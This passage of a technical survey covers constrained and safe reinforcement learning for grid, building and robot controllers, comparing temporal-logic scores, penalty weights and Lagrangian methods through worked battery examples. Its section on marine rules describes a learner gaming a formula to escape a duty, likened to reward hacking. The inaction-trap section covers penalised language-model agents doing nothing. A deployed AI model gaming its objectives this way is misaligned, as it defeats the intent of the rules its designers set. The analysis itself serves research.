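At k = 1 the gradient is spread well, but the score indicates a breach that did not happen. At k = 100 the score is nearly exact, but almost all the gradient goes to one step again. *STLCG++* (2025) describes the common compromise of starting with a low sharpness k and raising it during training.

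The smooth maximum errs in the more dangerous direction. Suppose a battery must reach a set charge at some point, and in three steps it falls short by 0.2, 0.25 and 0.3 kWh. With k = 1, the smooth maximum of these negative margins is +0.85, which wrongly indicates success. Subtracting the largest possible error, log(3), gives −0.25, which has the correct sign. A score is *sound* if it is never positive for a run that breaks the rule.

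Damera, Matheu and colleagues (2026), in *SparseMax-dSTL*, found both problems in simulation. When they required the uncorrected score to be non-negative, their optimiser returned a path for a wheeled robot that broke the rule. The corrected score was sound, but it spread its gradient too widely. For a robot arm working beside a person, the share of the gradient at the violating moments fell from 0.22 to 0.04 as the task grew from 10 to 80 seconds. Their alternative, sparsemax, gives exactly zero weight to every step whose margin is far enough from the worst, so the share stayed at 1 however long the arm waited. The proof covers only the sampled moments, so checking a limit once a minute can still miss a 20-second spike.

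The zeros also speed up planning. In a later paper, *Specification-Aware Sparse Differentiation* (2026), the same group solved a two-arm planning task up to 27 times faster than with the corrected score.

*Temporal Logic Tensor Networks* (2026) evaluates a run with the exact function and uses a smooth one only to compute the gradient. This keeps the score correct and the gradient useful, although the gradient is that of a slightly different function.

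### Rules with memory

Other rules besides time-limited voltage bands also require extra information in the state. Generators often have a minimum run time, because stopping soon after a start damages them. If a turbine has to run for at least four hours, whether the controller may stop it depends on how long ago it started, so the engineer adds a counter to the state. For a chance constraint, one extra binary variable can be enough. *Joint Chance Constrained Safe-Optimal Control* (2026) uses one to store whether the run has been safe so far.

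An average over 48 hours takes much more memory. Suppose a permit limits a plant's average hourly emissions to 100 units over any 48 hours, and the plant is exactly at the limit. The plant may emit 200 units in the next hour if the oldest reading in the window, which is about to drop out, was 200, but only 50 if that reading was 50. The average is the same in both cases, so a controller that receives only the average can comply only by being too cautious in the first case. With hourly readings, it needs the last 47 individual values. A fading average, which gives older readings less weight, requires storing only one number, but it is a different rule.

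Ride-through profiles require a timer, which must also be defined. In the inverter model of *A Proportional-Integral Model for Fractional Voltage Tripping of Distributed Energy Resources* (2024), all disconnection timers restart when the voltage returns to its normal range, so a dip interrupted by a brief recovery counts as two dips. A controller that measured time from the first dip would apply the wrong part of the curve.

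The conventional loss for voltage control, (v − 1)², does not depend on how long a voltage dip has lasted. At 0.5 pu it equals 0.25 whether the dip began 50 milliseconds or a second ago. *Reducing Data-Center Load Transfers with Ride-Through-Aware Voltage Control* (2026) multiplies this loss by a factor that depends on the voltage, the duration of the disturbance and the prescribed ride-through curve. The gradient can then grow as a data centre gets closer to disconnecting. In the paper's comparisons, more data centres stayed connected with this loss than with ordinary voltage tracking under the same limits on reactive power.

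A loss of this kind still does not guarantee compliance. *Synthesizing Voltage Ride-Through Controllers for Data Centers* (2026) notes that a standard penalty-based objective contains no clause of the grid code. A controller based on such an objective did comply in the paper's test when the objective penalized control actions only lightly, but that depended on a weight tuned by hand. The paper instead writes the code as a formula and searches for a controller that satisfies it. The search either returns a compliant controller or reports, before any fault occurs, that none exists for the assumed range of voltages.

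For longer sequences of duties, software can translate the formula into an automaton, a set of stages with conditions for moving between them. *Automaton Constrained Q-Learning* (2025) does this for STL tasks and looks up the condition that must hold in the current stage. The learner then needs only the current state and stage, not the whole history.

### Switches and simulators without gradients

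On/off decisions cause problems even when the rule is smooth. Suppose the house at 8 kW also has a heat pump that draws either 3 kW or nothing. A common trick is to treat the switch as a number between 0 and 1 during training. The optimum is then two-thirds on, which draws 2 kW and exactly meets the 10 kW limit. But the heat pump can't run at two-thirds, so the controller must either round up, which takes the house over the limit to 11 kW, or round down and leave the pump off.

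The likelihood-ratio identity handles switches without this trick, because the policy can output a probability of switching on, but the number of combinations is still a problem. *Reinforcement learning on the EPRI AI-ccelerating Unit Commitment benchmark* (2026) covers 51 generating units, which have about 2 × 10¹⁵ on-off combinations every hour and must stay on or off for minimum times. In its standard agents, software overrides any request that breaks those minimum times. The agent then updates on the action it chose, even if a different one was carried out, so it can learn that switching a unit off was good when the unit stayed on. Output layers that correct an action can also lose gradient information.

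Training that passes a surrogate's gradient back through the system needs a derivative at every step from the action to the margin, and many grid simulators do not provide one. Relays and protection switches also add jumps. An engineer can build a differentiable approximation of the simulator, but its errors become errors in the margin. The engineer can instead return to the likelihood-ratio identity, which treats the simulator as a black box. Surrogates remain useful there because a margin differs from run to run, while an indicator may be zero in all of them.

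### From legal text to a formula

All of these methods assume that someone has already written the rule in mathematical form. Krasowski (2024), in *Guaranteeing Complex Safety Specifications for Autonomous Vehicles via Reinforcement Learning*, calls this step tedious, even for something as intuitive as "never collide". If the definition is not tight enough, software may be able to prove only trivial actions safe, such as standing still at a junction. Her thesis formalises marine traffic rules in temporal logic, and these rules illustrate the difficulties.

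The international collision regulations for ships cover the case where two power-driven vessels are crossing with a risk of collision. The one that has the other on its starboard (right) side must keep out of the way, and it must take early and substantial action as far as possible. A simplified formula might read:

always [ crossing from starboard AND risk of collision → within 60 s, a turn of at least 20° ]

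A programmer has to decide that "early" means 60 seconds, "substantial" means 20° and a "risk of collision" exists if, say, the ships would pass within 500 m in the next ten minutes, because the regulations don't give these numbers. A court can interpret the terms after an accident, in light of the weather and traffic, but the programmer has to set the thresholds before training starts.

The margins also have different units, so the programmer has to scale them before taking a minimum. Suppose the ships are due to pass 450 m apart in eight minutes. The margins for a risk of collision, as fractions of their thresholds, are 50/500 = 0.1 and 2/10 = 0.2, and the smaller is 0.1. The ship has turned only 15° in its 60 seconds, a margin of −5/20 = −0.25. In STL, "if A then B" means "not A, or B", so its robustness is the larger of −0.1 and −0.25. This gives a score of −0.1, which means the ship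 is in breach.

The gradient of this score does not favour the turn because it acts only on the −0.1, which comes from the collision-risk condition. Training can raise the score by increasing the predicted passing distance from 450 to 501 m, for example by slowing the ship slightly, after which the duty no longer applies. Alcaraz (2026), in *What if Pinocchio Were a Reinforcement Learning Agent*, calls this kind of gaming norm avoidance and compares it to reward hacking, in which a learner earns a high reward in a way its designer did not intend. Here the result may be harmless, since a wider gap is safer. It would be worse if a ship could end its duty by changing its angle of approach. The collision regulations rule this out for overtaking, where a later change of bearing does not relieve the overtaking ship of its duty until it is past and clear. To encode that clause, the formula has to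 store which ship was overtaking.

Exceptions complicate the formula further. The other ship in a crossing must keep its course and speed, but it may manoeuvre once the first ship is clearly failing to act, and it must do so when the first ship can no longer avoid the collision alone. The regulations also let a ship depart from any rule to avoid immediate danger. Alcaraz notes that exceptions can have their own exceptions, and that finding them all is harder than stating the original norm. A formula that omits an exception can force the controller into a collision that the law would have let it avoid.

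Duties can also conflict. With three ships, one may have to hold its course for the second and turn for the third. No action satisfies both formulas, and taking the minimum of their scores only favours the less severe breach, as measured by whatever scaling the programmer chose. The European generator code avoids some of these conflicts by ranking its requirements. Alcaraz's approach leaves such judgements to a separate component that supervises the learner and weighs arguments from several parties, such as the user, the manufacturer and the law.

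### Learning the constraint from language or preferences

Some researchers try to avoid translating rules by hand. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Natural Language Constraints* (Yang, Hu and colleagues, 2021) collected 984 constraints in plain English for a grid world and 2,381 for simulated robots. One example is "Do not visit the lava before visiting the water", whose formula has to count every visit to lava that has no earlier visit to water. Their network takes a sentence as input and marks the forbidden cells on a map and the number of visits allowed. For rules that depend on order, the network also needed a memory. The method earned up to 11 times the reward of earlier methods with up to 1.8 times fewer violations, but Yang and colleagues say the benchmark is far from solved. They also aimed to reduce violations on average, and if the network misinterprets a sentence, the controller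 could end up following the wrong rule.

Other methods infer the constraint from human judgements, which suits requirements that people recognise but can't easily define, such as comfortable driving. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, had annotators compare pairs of runs and label each run safe or unsafe. The standard Bradley–Terry model infers costs from the comparisons by assuming that the probability of preferring one run depends on the difference between the two runs' costs. The model can rank every run correctly and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose nine runs each have a cost 1 below the threshold and a tenth has a cost 20 above it. The true average is 1.1 above the threshold, so the policy is unsafe. If the model puts the tenth run only 2 above the threshold, the ranking and labels are still correct, but the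 estimated average is 0.7 below the threshold and the policy appears safe.

Their remedy adds a dead zone, which pushes the estimated cost of unsafe runs beyond a set distance above the threshold. They prove that this gives the learned costs a heavier tail than the standard model does, but not that the tail matches the true one, so the size of the dead zone is another setting that someone has to choose. The problem arises because the constraint applies to an average. If every run has to be safe, the sign of each run's cost is enough, and the learned model only has to classify runs correctly as safe or unsafe, including kinds that no annotator has seen.

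## Penalties in the loss or reward

Once a rule has become a cost, the simplest way to train on it is to subtract that cost from the reward. Training then maximises

E[G] − w × E[c₀ + γc₁ + γ²c₂ + …]

The engineer chooses the weight w before training, which sets how much reward one unit of cost cancels. The rest of the algorithm can stay the same because it still receives one number per step. In supervised learning, engineers add the weighted cost to the loss, the number that training minimizes.

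The practice is common in energy control. The controller in *Optimizing Energy Management of Smart Grid using Reinforcement Learning* (2025) minimises energy losses plus a weighted penalty for exceeding line ratings and voltage limits. *A Reinforcement Learning Approach for Optimal Control in Microgrids* (2025) deducts a weighted amount from the reward for any part of a charging request that the battery cannot carry out. The weights often have little justification. Liebeskind, Bhend and colleagues (2026), in *Comfort as a Constraint or as a Cost in Reinforcement Learning*, cite a review of 79 studies that found 68 reward structures with weights chosen by trial.

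### Linear, quadratic and fixed penalties

For the battery at 8 kW of demand, a linear penalty turns the reward into a − w × max(0, a − 2). The slope is still 1 below the limit but 1 − w above it. With a weight of 0.9, the reward keeps rising slightly above the limit, so the best action is +5. With a weight of 1.1, the reward falls above the limit, so the best action is +2. With a weight of exactly 1, every action from +2 to +5 scores the same.

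The threshold of 1 is the limit's *shadow price*, the extra reward the controller could earn if the limit were one kilowatt looser. Any weight above the shadow price gives the same lawful action, so mathematicians call the linear penalty *exact*.

With a quadratic penalty, (w/2) × max(0, a − 2)², the slope of the reward minus the penalty is 1 − w(a − 2) above the 2 kW limit. This slope reaches zero at a = 2 + 1/w, so the best action always exceeds the limit by 1/w kW, however large the weight w is.

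| Weight w | Best action, linear penalty (kW) | Best action, quadratic penalty (kW) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | +5 | +4 |
| 2 | +2 | +2.5 |
| 10 | +2 | +2.1 |
| 100 | +2 | +2.01 |

The quadratic penalty fails because its slope is zero at the limit, where the reward has a slope of 1. An engineer can compensate by starting the penalty before the limit. With a weight of 10 and a penalty that starts at 1.9 kW, the best action is exactly +2. But if cheaper electricity doubles the reward per kilowatt, the best action moves to +2.1. With a linear penalty of weight 1.5, the same change would exceed the limit by more, because the shadow price rises to 2, above the weight, and the best action jumps to +5.

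*Battery Energy Storage Sizing in PV Ramp-Rate Smoothing* (2026) uses a linear penalty against new peaks in battery power because a penalty on the squared excess barely discourages small breaches. A separate component first excludes forbidden actions, so the penalties only rank the permitted ones.

A fixed penalty, which deducts the same amount for any breach, can still train a partly random policy. Suppose the battery's action varies around its mean with a standard deviation of 1 kW (again ignoring the battery's own rating). With a penalty of 10, the best mean is +0.34 kW and 4.8% of actions exceed the limit. With a penalty of 100, the best mean is −0.72 kW and 0.33% of actions exceed it. The larger penalty lowers mean charging by about 1 kW, and no finite penalty eliminates breaches while the policy remains random.

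### Why a large enough penalty should work

The shadow-price argument covers a single decision. Over a whole run, a controller can earn reward for a mistake that causes a breach much later, so it is less obvious that a finite penalty is enough. *Safe Value Functions* (Massiani, Heim and colleagues, 2021) proved that a finite penalty can be enough in a setting where a failure incurs a one-off penalty p and ends the run.

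The proof assumes that a system outside the set of recoverable states fails within T steps, whatever the controller does. A controller that leaves this set therefore incurs the penalty p, which discounting reduces to no less than γᵀp. Rewards are bounded, so the return it can collect before failure is bounded too. A controller that stays among recoverable states never incurs the penalty, so its return does not depend on p. Raising p can therefore make the return from leaving the recoverable set arbitrarily low without changing the return from staying in it. Above some finite threshold p*, leaving is worse than staying from every recoverable state, so every optimal controller is safe.

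Such a controller is also the best of the safe ones, because the penalty has not altered their scores. A penalty far above p* changes nothing further, which answers the common worry that heavy penalties distort the task. In steps of discrete time, the sufficient size is

p* = [ r_U × (1 − γ^(T+1)) / (1 − γ) + (r_out − r_in) / γ − V_min ] / γ^T

Here r_U is the highest reward in any unrecoverable state, r_out is the highest reward for a step that ends outside the recoverable set, and r_in is the lowest reward for a step that ends inside it. V_min is the lowest return that the best safe controller achieves from any recoverable state.

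Suppose the battery controller acts once a minute, and a breach trips the main breaker and ends the run. A battery with slightly too little charge at 4 p.m. may not run out until just before 7 p.m., so T is 180. Rewards range from −5 to +5. Assuming the worst case for every term, the formula gives a penalty threshold of about 19 billion for a discount factor of 0.9, 5,700 for 0.99 and 7,000 for 0.999. The threshold is so high at 0.9 because a penalty three hours away is discounted to almost nothing. It rises again between 0.99 and 0.999 because the low rewards that may come with staying safe count for more.

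It helps to penalise the earliest event that makes a breach certain. If the engineer could apply the penalty as soon as the battery left the recoverable set, T would be 0 and the threshold for a discount factor of 0.9 would fall from 19 billion to 66. But the engineer would need to know the recoverable set to do this, and could then forbid the actions that leave it instead of penalising them.

The penalty needed also depends on the shape of the reward. Massiani and colleagues simulated a satellite that a small thruster holds in orbit. When the only reward was for reaching the right orbit, any positive penalty was enough. When they rewarded the satellite for being near the right height at any speed, the penalty had to reach 111, because the satellite could collect reward while moving too fast to be saved. A reward that discouraged high speed and thrust raised the threshold to 136.

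### Limits of the theorem

An engineer rarely knows the longest time to failure or the worst return of a safe controller, so the formula mostly shows what raises or lowers the threshold. *Safe Reinforcement Learning by Imagining the Near Future* (2022) derives a threshold by similar reasoning and also needs a bound on the number of steps to failure. *ROSARL* (2023) instead estimates a penalty during training from the learner's predictions of future reward. This estimate depends on the environment's diameter (roughly, how long it can take to cross the environment) and on how much control the learner has over where it ends up.

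The theorem also assumes that the same action in the same state always has the same result. Massiani and colleagues expect it to extend to systems with disturbances, provided that some states remain safe under every disturbance. If no states do, as with a house whose demand has no upper bound, they expect penalties to make the controller worse at its task.

The theorem also doesn't cover a limit that tolerates some breaches. In one of the paper's examples, a controller can take a safe action that earns nothing or an unsafe one that earns a reward and then fails, and its risk budget allows the unsafe action 10% of the time. The best policy always takes the unsafe action if the penalty is below 10 and never takes it if the penalty is above 10. At exactly 10, every probability of taking the unsafe action scores the same, so the penalty doesn't steer training towards 10%. A fixed penalty therefore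 suits a risk budget of zero better than the positive budgets common in safe reinforcement learning.

The proof's largest limitation is that it covers optimal controllers rather than trained ones. It treats each state's value separately, but a neural network uses the same weights for all states, so a large negative value outside the recoverable set can distort the estimates inside it. Massiani and colleagues leave open whether a finite penalty still guarantees safety in that case. Their *Viability of Future Actions* studies algorithms that add a bonus for randomness to the reward, as many popular ones do. With these algorithms, no finite penalty gives exact safety, because the optimal policy assigns every action some probability. But when the penalty is above a finite threshold, the most likely action in each recoverable state is safe, so an engineer can deploy a controller that always takes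 that action.

### Evidence from building control

Two experiments with heating and ventilation tested the theory of exact penalties. Both used model predictive control, in which software plans the next actions with a model of the building, carries out the first, and plans again. This method can use the same model and solver with either a penalty or a constraint, so any difference in the results comes from how the software treats the limit.

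Chen, Mohorčič and colleagues (2026), in *Should Service Requirements Be Scalarized or Constrained When Minimizing Costs?*, required room temperatures to stay within a comfort band with the least energy use and carbon emissions. On 30 training scenarios, linear penalties with weights of 10,000 and 100,000 came within 0.2% of the hard constraint's score. A weight of 3,000 cut energy and carbon by 3% but increased the loss of comfort sixfold, and at 1,000 the controller in effect stopped keeping rooms comfortable.

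A penalty weight of 10,000 did best on the training scenarios, but it scored 3.9% worse than the hard constraint on 48 unseen buildings and 11.6% worse in Phoenix. The constraint's shadow price varies with building and climate, so a weight above it in one place can be below it in another. A weight of 100,000 matched the hard constraint everywhere, but at that weight the penalty had no advantage over the hard constraint, which needs no weight.

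Liebeskind and colleagues tested twelve penalty weights, from 0.02 to 2, in controllers for a heat pump in a simulated house in Brussels. Most of the change in energy use came between weights of about 0.05 and 0.4. Above that range, the energy needed to avoid one more degree-hour of discomfort grew about a hundredfold, and the penalised controllers behaved increasingly like one under the hard constraint.

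Their experiment also shows that penalties are useful when a constraint can't be met. Some test periods began with the house already outside its comfort band, so no controller could have met the constraint at every step. A penalised problem still has a best action in such cases, whereas a problem with a hard constraint has no solution. For the battery at 16 kW of demand, the best action is full discharge for any linear penalty weight above 1.

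### The case for constraints

Ramirez, Hashemizadeh and Lacoste-Julien (2025), in *Position*, argue that fixed penalties are often the wrong default for non-negotiable requirements. They object to the common practice of adding the constrained quantity itself to the loss, rather than only its excess over the limit.

For the battery, this would mean penalising every kilowatt the house draws from the grid, with a reward of a − w(8 + a). The slope of this reward in a is 1 − w everywhere. A weight below 1 leads to +5, which overloads the connection, and a weight above 1 leads to −5, which empties the battery needlessly. At exactly 1, all actions score the same. The 10 kW limit does not appear in the formula, so no value of w rewards stopping there over every other action.

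Ramirez and colleagues give an example in which even the right weight fails. The task is to minimise cos x for x between 0 and π/2, subject to sin x ≤ 0.5. Over this range cos x falls and sin x rises, so the solution is the largest x that the limit allows, which is π/6. The penalised version minimises cos x + c sin x. Its values at the two ends of the range and at the true solution are:

| Weight c | x = 0 | x = π/6 (solution) | x = π/2 |
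|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 1 | 1.12 | 0.5 |
| 0.577 | 1 | 1.15 | 0.58 |
| 1 | 1 | 1.37 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 1.87 | 2 |

The penalised loss is always lowest at an end of the range. With a weight below 1, the minimum is at π/2, where sin x is 1, twice the limit. With a weight above 1, it is at 0, which is well within the limit but gives the worst possible value of cos x. A weight of 0.577, the Lagrange multiplier at the solution, makes the slope zero at π/6, but the curve bends downwards everywhere, so π/6 is a maximum. In a convex problem, where such curves bend upwards, the right weight would make the solution a minimum. Training a neural network is rarely a convex problem, and checking for convexity near the solution would require solving the constrained problem first.

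Ramirez and colleagues exempt classical penalty methods, which penalise only the violation, and their example shows why. If the function to minimise is cos x + c × max(0, sin x − 0.5), its value is 0.87 at π/6 and c/2 at π/2, so any weight c above 1.73 makes π/6, which satisfies the limit, the best point. Gradient descent can still miss it, depending on where it starts. With a weight of 2, the function has a local maximum at about x = 1.11, and a search that starts to the right of it ends at π/2, which violates the limit.

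Their second objection is that tuning the weight takes repeated training runs. They trained a small image classifier that was allowed to use at most half of its parameters. A weight of 0.001 left 84.5% in use and a weight of 1 left 25.3%, and they needed five more training runs to find that 0.221 gave 50.5%. In another test, a classifier had to assign one class an average probability of at least 70%. None of 20 weights between 0 and 100 came within a percentage point of that target. A weight of 1 gave 54%, while the next weight, 2.15, gave 75% but reduced accuracy to 74%. A method that adjusts the weight during training hit the target for 15 of 20 settings, with 84% accuracy. Ramirez and colleagues concede that a finer search might have found a suitable fixed weight between 1 and 2.15.

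This objection is weaker for a linear penalty on the excess, because every weight above the shadow price gives the same optimum, so the engineer doesn't have to find one correct value. The objection still applies to quadratic penalties, and to linear penalties when the shadow price varies between sites.

The third objection is that penalties make it harder to hold people accountable for loosening a limit. A constraint sets a level that anyone can check, such as 10 kW, and raising it to 13 kW is a visible decision. If an engineer instead lowers the battery's penalty weight from 1.1 to 0.9, the change looks like ordinary tuning because the weight doesn't specify a level, but the house now draws 13 kW. Grid codes set the level by law, so an inspector can still measure the result against it. The objection matters more for limits that a company sets itself, and for teams that choose between trained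 controllers by their total score.

Ramirez and colleagues also consider five counterarguments:

- Some quantities are preferences without a clear threshold. They accept this, and recommend penalties for such cases.
- Penalties fit into ordinary training software. They reply that methods with adjustable weights keep most of that software and added only about 2% to 5% to training time in their tests.
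- A moderately tuned penalty often gives acceptable results. In their view, an acceptable trade-off is not the same as meeting a requirement.
- Constrained training can oscillate or fail to converge. They agree, but point out that a penalised problem is just as noisy and non-convex, with the difficulty moved into the choice of weight.
- A constraint met on training data may fail on new data. That is equally true of penalties.

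In Chen and colleagues' building task, the scoring rule gave comfort a weight of 0.6, about four times its shadow price, so meeting the temperature band exactly was worthwhile. When they rescored the same runs with a comfort weight of 0.006, a penalised controller that let temperatures drift beat the hard constraint by 28%. By that test, a penalty is the right choice for a preference, where the gain from a breach can outweigh the harm. Someone may be able to put a price on an hour at 18 °C, but the household's power limit is a requirement, because the connection agreement doesn't let the household buy extra kilowatts.

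### Over-caution and inaction

Weights that are too small are dangerous, and the theory allows any larger one. A huge weight is therefore reasonable for a solver that works out the best action exactly, but it causes problems for a learner that moves in small steps.

In the battery example, each update changes the action by 0.5 times the gradient. With a linear penalty weight of 11, the slope above the limit is −10, so when the action climbs to +2.5 kW, the next update drops it to −2.5 kW. It then takes ten more updates to return to +2.5 kW. Over each cycle, the action averages 0 instead of +2 kW and exceeds the limit once. Dividing the step size by ten reduces the swing to 0.5 kW, but the first climb from 0 to +2 kW then takes 40 updates instead of four.

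In *CSPO*, Belouadah, Kubler and Le Traon (2026) describe the same dilemma in simulated robots, where penalty methods become too cautious or keep breaking the limit unless they are carefully tuned. Both failures appear in their comparison on nine tasks with a cost budget of 25. IPO, whose penalty grows without bound as the cost approaches the budget, ended above 25 on eight tasks. EPO, which learns its penalty with a separate network, stayed within the budget on eight, but used only about half of it on four of the five walking and swimming tasks. On one of these, a four-legged walker, it earned 15% less reward than the paper's proposed method.

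Penalties for early failures can leave a controller too cautious to learn its task. In *Safety Representations for Safer Policy Learning*, Mani, Mai and colleagues (2025) trained a controller to cross a small grid-world island, where stepping into the water incurred a penalty and ended the run. After its first failures, the controller assigned low values to all states, including those far from the water. It stopped exploring and moved back and forth between two or three cells near the start until time ran out, which was safe but meant it never reliably reached the goal. When Mani and colleagues added the distance to the nearest water to its input, the controller could distinguish risky cells from safe ones and learned the task. The equivalent for the battery is to include the remaining margin below 10 kW in the state.

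A sufficient penalty weight ensures that the best controller respects the limit, but training may not find that controller. Chen and colleagues also trained neural-network controllers on their building task, using the official score as the reward. The score's comfort weight was about four times the shadow price they had measured for predictive control, yet the controller trained with this fixed penalty did not learn to keep rooms within the band.

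In the extreme case, the controller does nothing. If the battery's reward consisted only of the penalty, every action up to +2 would score 0, the highest possible value, and a policy that started at 0 would never move. Li and Shi (2026) call this the inaction trap in *RLVP*. They trained language models to carry out tasks such as system administration under rules like "verify a precondition before acting". When training used a penalty but no reward for finishing the task, the success rate fell to zero in every repetition.

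With the task reward restored, the penalty reduced violations on a benchmark of real shell commands from 3.7 to 0.7 per task, while productive actions rose from about 4 to about 13. The success rate stayed low, at roughly one task in ten in both cases. Li and Shi recommend penalising specific forbidden actions and never a lack of progress, since the easiest way to avoid unproductive steps is to take no steps. They also reward the compliant alternative and show the learner a few examples of it early in training.

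### When a penalty rewards the breach

Some methods scale down the reward after a breach instead of subtracting a penalty from it. One of them, Constraints as Terminations, multiplies the rewards for that step and all later ones by 1 − δ, where δ grows with the size of the breach. For a hard limit, δ is 1, so any breach reduces these rewards to zero.

Belmonte-Baeza, Cazorla and colleagues found a flaw in this scheme while training a simulated four-legged robot with an arm (*Learning Safety-Constrained Whole-Body Loco-Manipulation for Lunar Surface Operations*, 2026). Designers usually include negative terms in the reward, such as a penalty for power use, and the multiplier shrinks those too. Suppose a step earns 1 for the task and loses 3 for power, a total of −2. A breach with δ = 0.25 improves the total to −1.5, and a breach of a hard limit improves it to 0. The incentive to breach a limit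 is strongest and most harmful for violent movements, which use a lot of power and often exceed limits on torque and speed.

The battery has the same problem whenever it has to discharge. When demand is 12 kW, the best allowed action is −2, which gives a reward of −2. If a breach sets the reward to 0, the controller gets a higher reward by overloading the connection.

Belmonte-Baeza and colleagues solve this by making every term of the reward zero or positive. They replace the deduction for power use with a bonus that is largest at zero power and shrinks as power rises, so scaling the reward down never increases it. For the battery, adding 5 to every reward has the same effect, and the lawful action then earns 3 while the breach earns 0.

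In simulation, the robot trained with constraints broke no hard limits and spent as little as a tenth as much time beyond its soft limits as a robot trained without constraints. The paper caps δ at 0.25 for the soft limits and describes these limits as strong preferences rather than guarantees, because the best policy under such a cap still breaks a limit when the gain outweighs the expected loss of reward.

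## Constrained optimisation during training

A penalty enforces a limit only if its weight exceeds the limit's shadow price, which varies between sites and with the price of electricity. Constrained training methods don't require knowing the right weight in advance. The most common, the Lagrangian method, treats the weight as a multiplier, λ, which it raises while the average of the constrained quantity is above its allowed value and lowers when the average is below.

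### Deriving the two updates

Let J(θ) be the average return of a policy with weights θ, C(θ) its average cost and d the budget. The task is to maximise J(θ) subject to C(θ) ≤ d. The Lagrangian combines the two:

L(θ, λ) = J(θ) − λ(C(θ) − d), with λ ≥ 0

Suppose an opponent sees the policy, then chooses λ to make L as small as possible. If the policy is over budget, the bracket is positive and a huge λ makes L arbitrarily low. If the policy is within budget, the opponent can do no better than λ = 0, which leaves L equal to J. The policy with the highest L against this opponent is therefore the best one that meets the constraint:

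max over θ of [ min over λ ≥ 0 of L(θ, λ) ]

Training alternates between the two sides, with step sizes α and η:

θ ← θ + α(∇J(θ) − λ∇C(θ))

λ ← max(0, λ + η(C(θ) − d))

The first update is ordinary reinforcement learning, with reward minus λ times cost in place of the reward. The second raises λ in proportion to how far the cost exceeds the budget, and lowers it, though never below zero, when the cost is under budget.

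Suppose the battery's rule limits the house's average import to 10 kW. The cost is then the import, 8 + a, and the Lagrangian is a − λ(8 + a − 10), or (1 − λ)a + 2λ. Its slope in a is 1 − λ, so the best action is +5 for any multiplier below 1 and −5 for any above 1. The table shows the multiplier in each round, starting from 0.35 with η = 0.1 and assuming the policy reaches its best action every time.

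| Round | Multiplier | Best action (kW) | Import (kW) | Next multiplier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.35 | +5 | 13 | 0.65 |
| 2 | 0.65 | +5 | 13 | 0.95 |
| 3 | 0.95 | +5 | 13 | 1.25 |
| 4 | 1.25 | −5 | 3 | 0.55 |
| 5 | 0.55 | +5 | 13 | 0.85 |
| 6 | 0.85 | +5 | 13 | 1.15 |
| 7 | 1.15 | −5 | 3 | 0.45 |
| 8 | 0.45 | +5 | 13 | 0.75 |
| 9 | 0.75 | +5 | 13 | 1.05 |
| 10 | 1.05 | −5 | 3 | 0.35 |

After ten rounds the multiplier is back at 0.35 and the cycle repeats. Over those ten rounds, the average import is exactly 10 kW and the average reward is 2, the best possible. But no single round has a good policy, because seven overload the connection and the other three drain the battery for no reason. An engineer who stops training after round 9 installs a controller that always charges at 5 kW. A smaller η keeps the multiplier closer to 1, but the action still jumps between the two extremes.

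The multiplier can jump in the same way because L is also linear in λ. For a fixed policy, the exact best multiplier is either zero or the largest value allowed, which Yu, Song and colleagues (2026) call a bang-bang response in *Structural Dual Adaptation for Safe Reinforcement Learning*. They change the multiplier's objective to avoid these jumps, and their method met the average-cost budget in all six of their test settings.

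### What a zero duality gap guarantees

An algorithm that finds the best policy for each multiplier reverses the order of the game, because the opponent now chooses λ first. This reversed version is the *dual problem*:

min over λ ≥ 0 of D(λ), where D(λ) = max over θ of L(θ, λ)

The value of the dual problem is never below the best return that the constraint allows. The difference between them is the duality gap, and if it is large, we learn little about the original problem by solving the dual. *Constrained Reinforcement Learning Has Zero Duality Gap* (Paternain, Chamon and colleagues, 2019) proves that the gap is zero if rewards and costs are bounded and at least one policy meets the constraint with some margin (Slater's condition).

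The result is surprising because duality gaps normally vanish only in convex problems, and the return is not a concave function of the policy. The proof instead describes each policy by its occupancy measure, the discounted share of time it spends in each state taking each action. Average reward and average cost are weighted sums of these shares, so both are linear in the occupancy measure. Any weighted average of two occupancy measures is also the occupancy measure of some policy. The best achievable return is therefore a concave function of the budget, which is enough to close the gap. Restricting the policies to neural networks adds little error. If a network can imitate any policy to within ε, its occupancy measure is off by at most ε/(1 − γ), or 100ε for a discount factor of 0.99.

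For the battery, D(λ) is 5 − 3λ up to λ = 1 and 7λ − 5 beyond it. Its minimum is 2, at λ = 1, which equals the best lawful reward, so the gap is zero. But at λ = 1 the Lagrangian is 2 for every action from −5 to +5, so the optimal multiplier does not determine which action to take. The theorem guarantees that the two optimal values are equal, but not that the multiplier will produce the optimal policy.

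*State Augmented Constrained Reinforcement Learning* (Calvo-Fullana, Paternain and colleagues, 2021) shows that this is common. In its example, a robot moves between a base and two regions. It must spend at least a third of its time in each region and as much of the rest as possible at the base. Tossing a coin at every move solves the task. Now suppose the robot earns 1 for each step at the base and a fixed weight for each step in a region. If both weights are below 1, the best policy spends half the time at the base, which leaves too little for the two regions. If one weight is above 1 and larger than the other, the robot stays in that region forever. If both are exactly 1, all policies earn the same reward.

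Ties generally arise because a constrained task often requires a random policy, while a task without constraints always has a non-random optimal policy. At the right multiplier, the random policy must be optimal for the combined reward, so it ties with at least one non-random policy that may break the constraint. In *Last-Iterate Convergent Policy Gradient Primal-Dual Methods for Constrained MDPs*, Ding, Zhang and colleagues (2023) call it the "scalarization fallacy" to fix the multiplier, even at its best value, and treat what remains as an ordinary task.

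Randomness also resolves the example from Ramirez and colleagues in which no penalty weight led to the solution. The task was to minimise cos x while keeping sin x at or below 0.5, and the solution was π/6, where cos x is 0.87. If the limit applies only to the average, a policy can choose x = 0 half the time and x = π/2 the other half. Sin x and cos x then both average 0.5, so the policy meets the limit and achieves a lower cos x than the fixed solution. This closes the duality gap, but half of the choices have a sin x of 1, twice the limit.

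### Making the multiplier an input

The battery's training met the constraint over the whole sequence of rounds, although no single round was any good. Calvo-Fullana and colleagues prove that, in general, if the multiplier keeps updating, the average cost over time meets the constraint with probability 1 and the average reward is within ηB²/2 of the optimum. Here η is the step size and B is the largest difference between one step's cost and the budget. For the battery, B is 7 kW, so a step size of 0.01 guarantees an average reward within 0.245 of the optimum of 2.

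Their remedy is to keep updating the multiplier λ after training. They add it to the state, so the policy receives the current λ along with the usual observations. During training, the algorithm draws states and multipliers at random and learns the best action for each pair. In operation the policy is fixed, but the controller continues to update λ from the costs it incurs. λ therefore tracks the system's accumulated shortfall against its requirement, and the behaviour switches when that shortfall grows too large.

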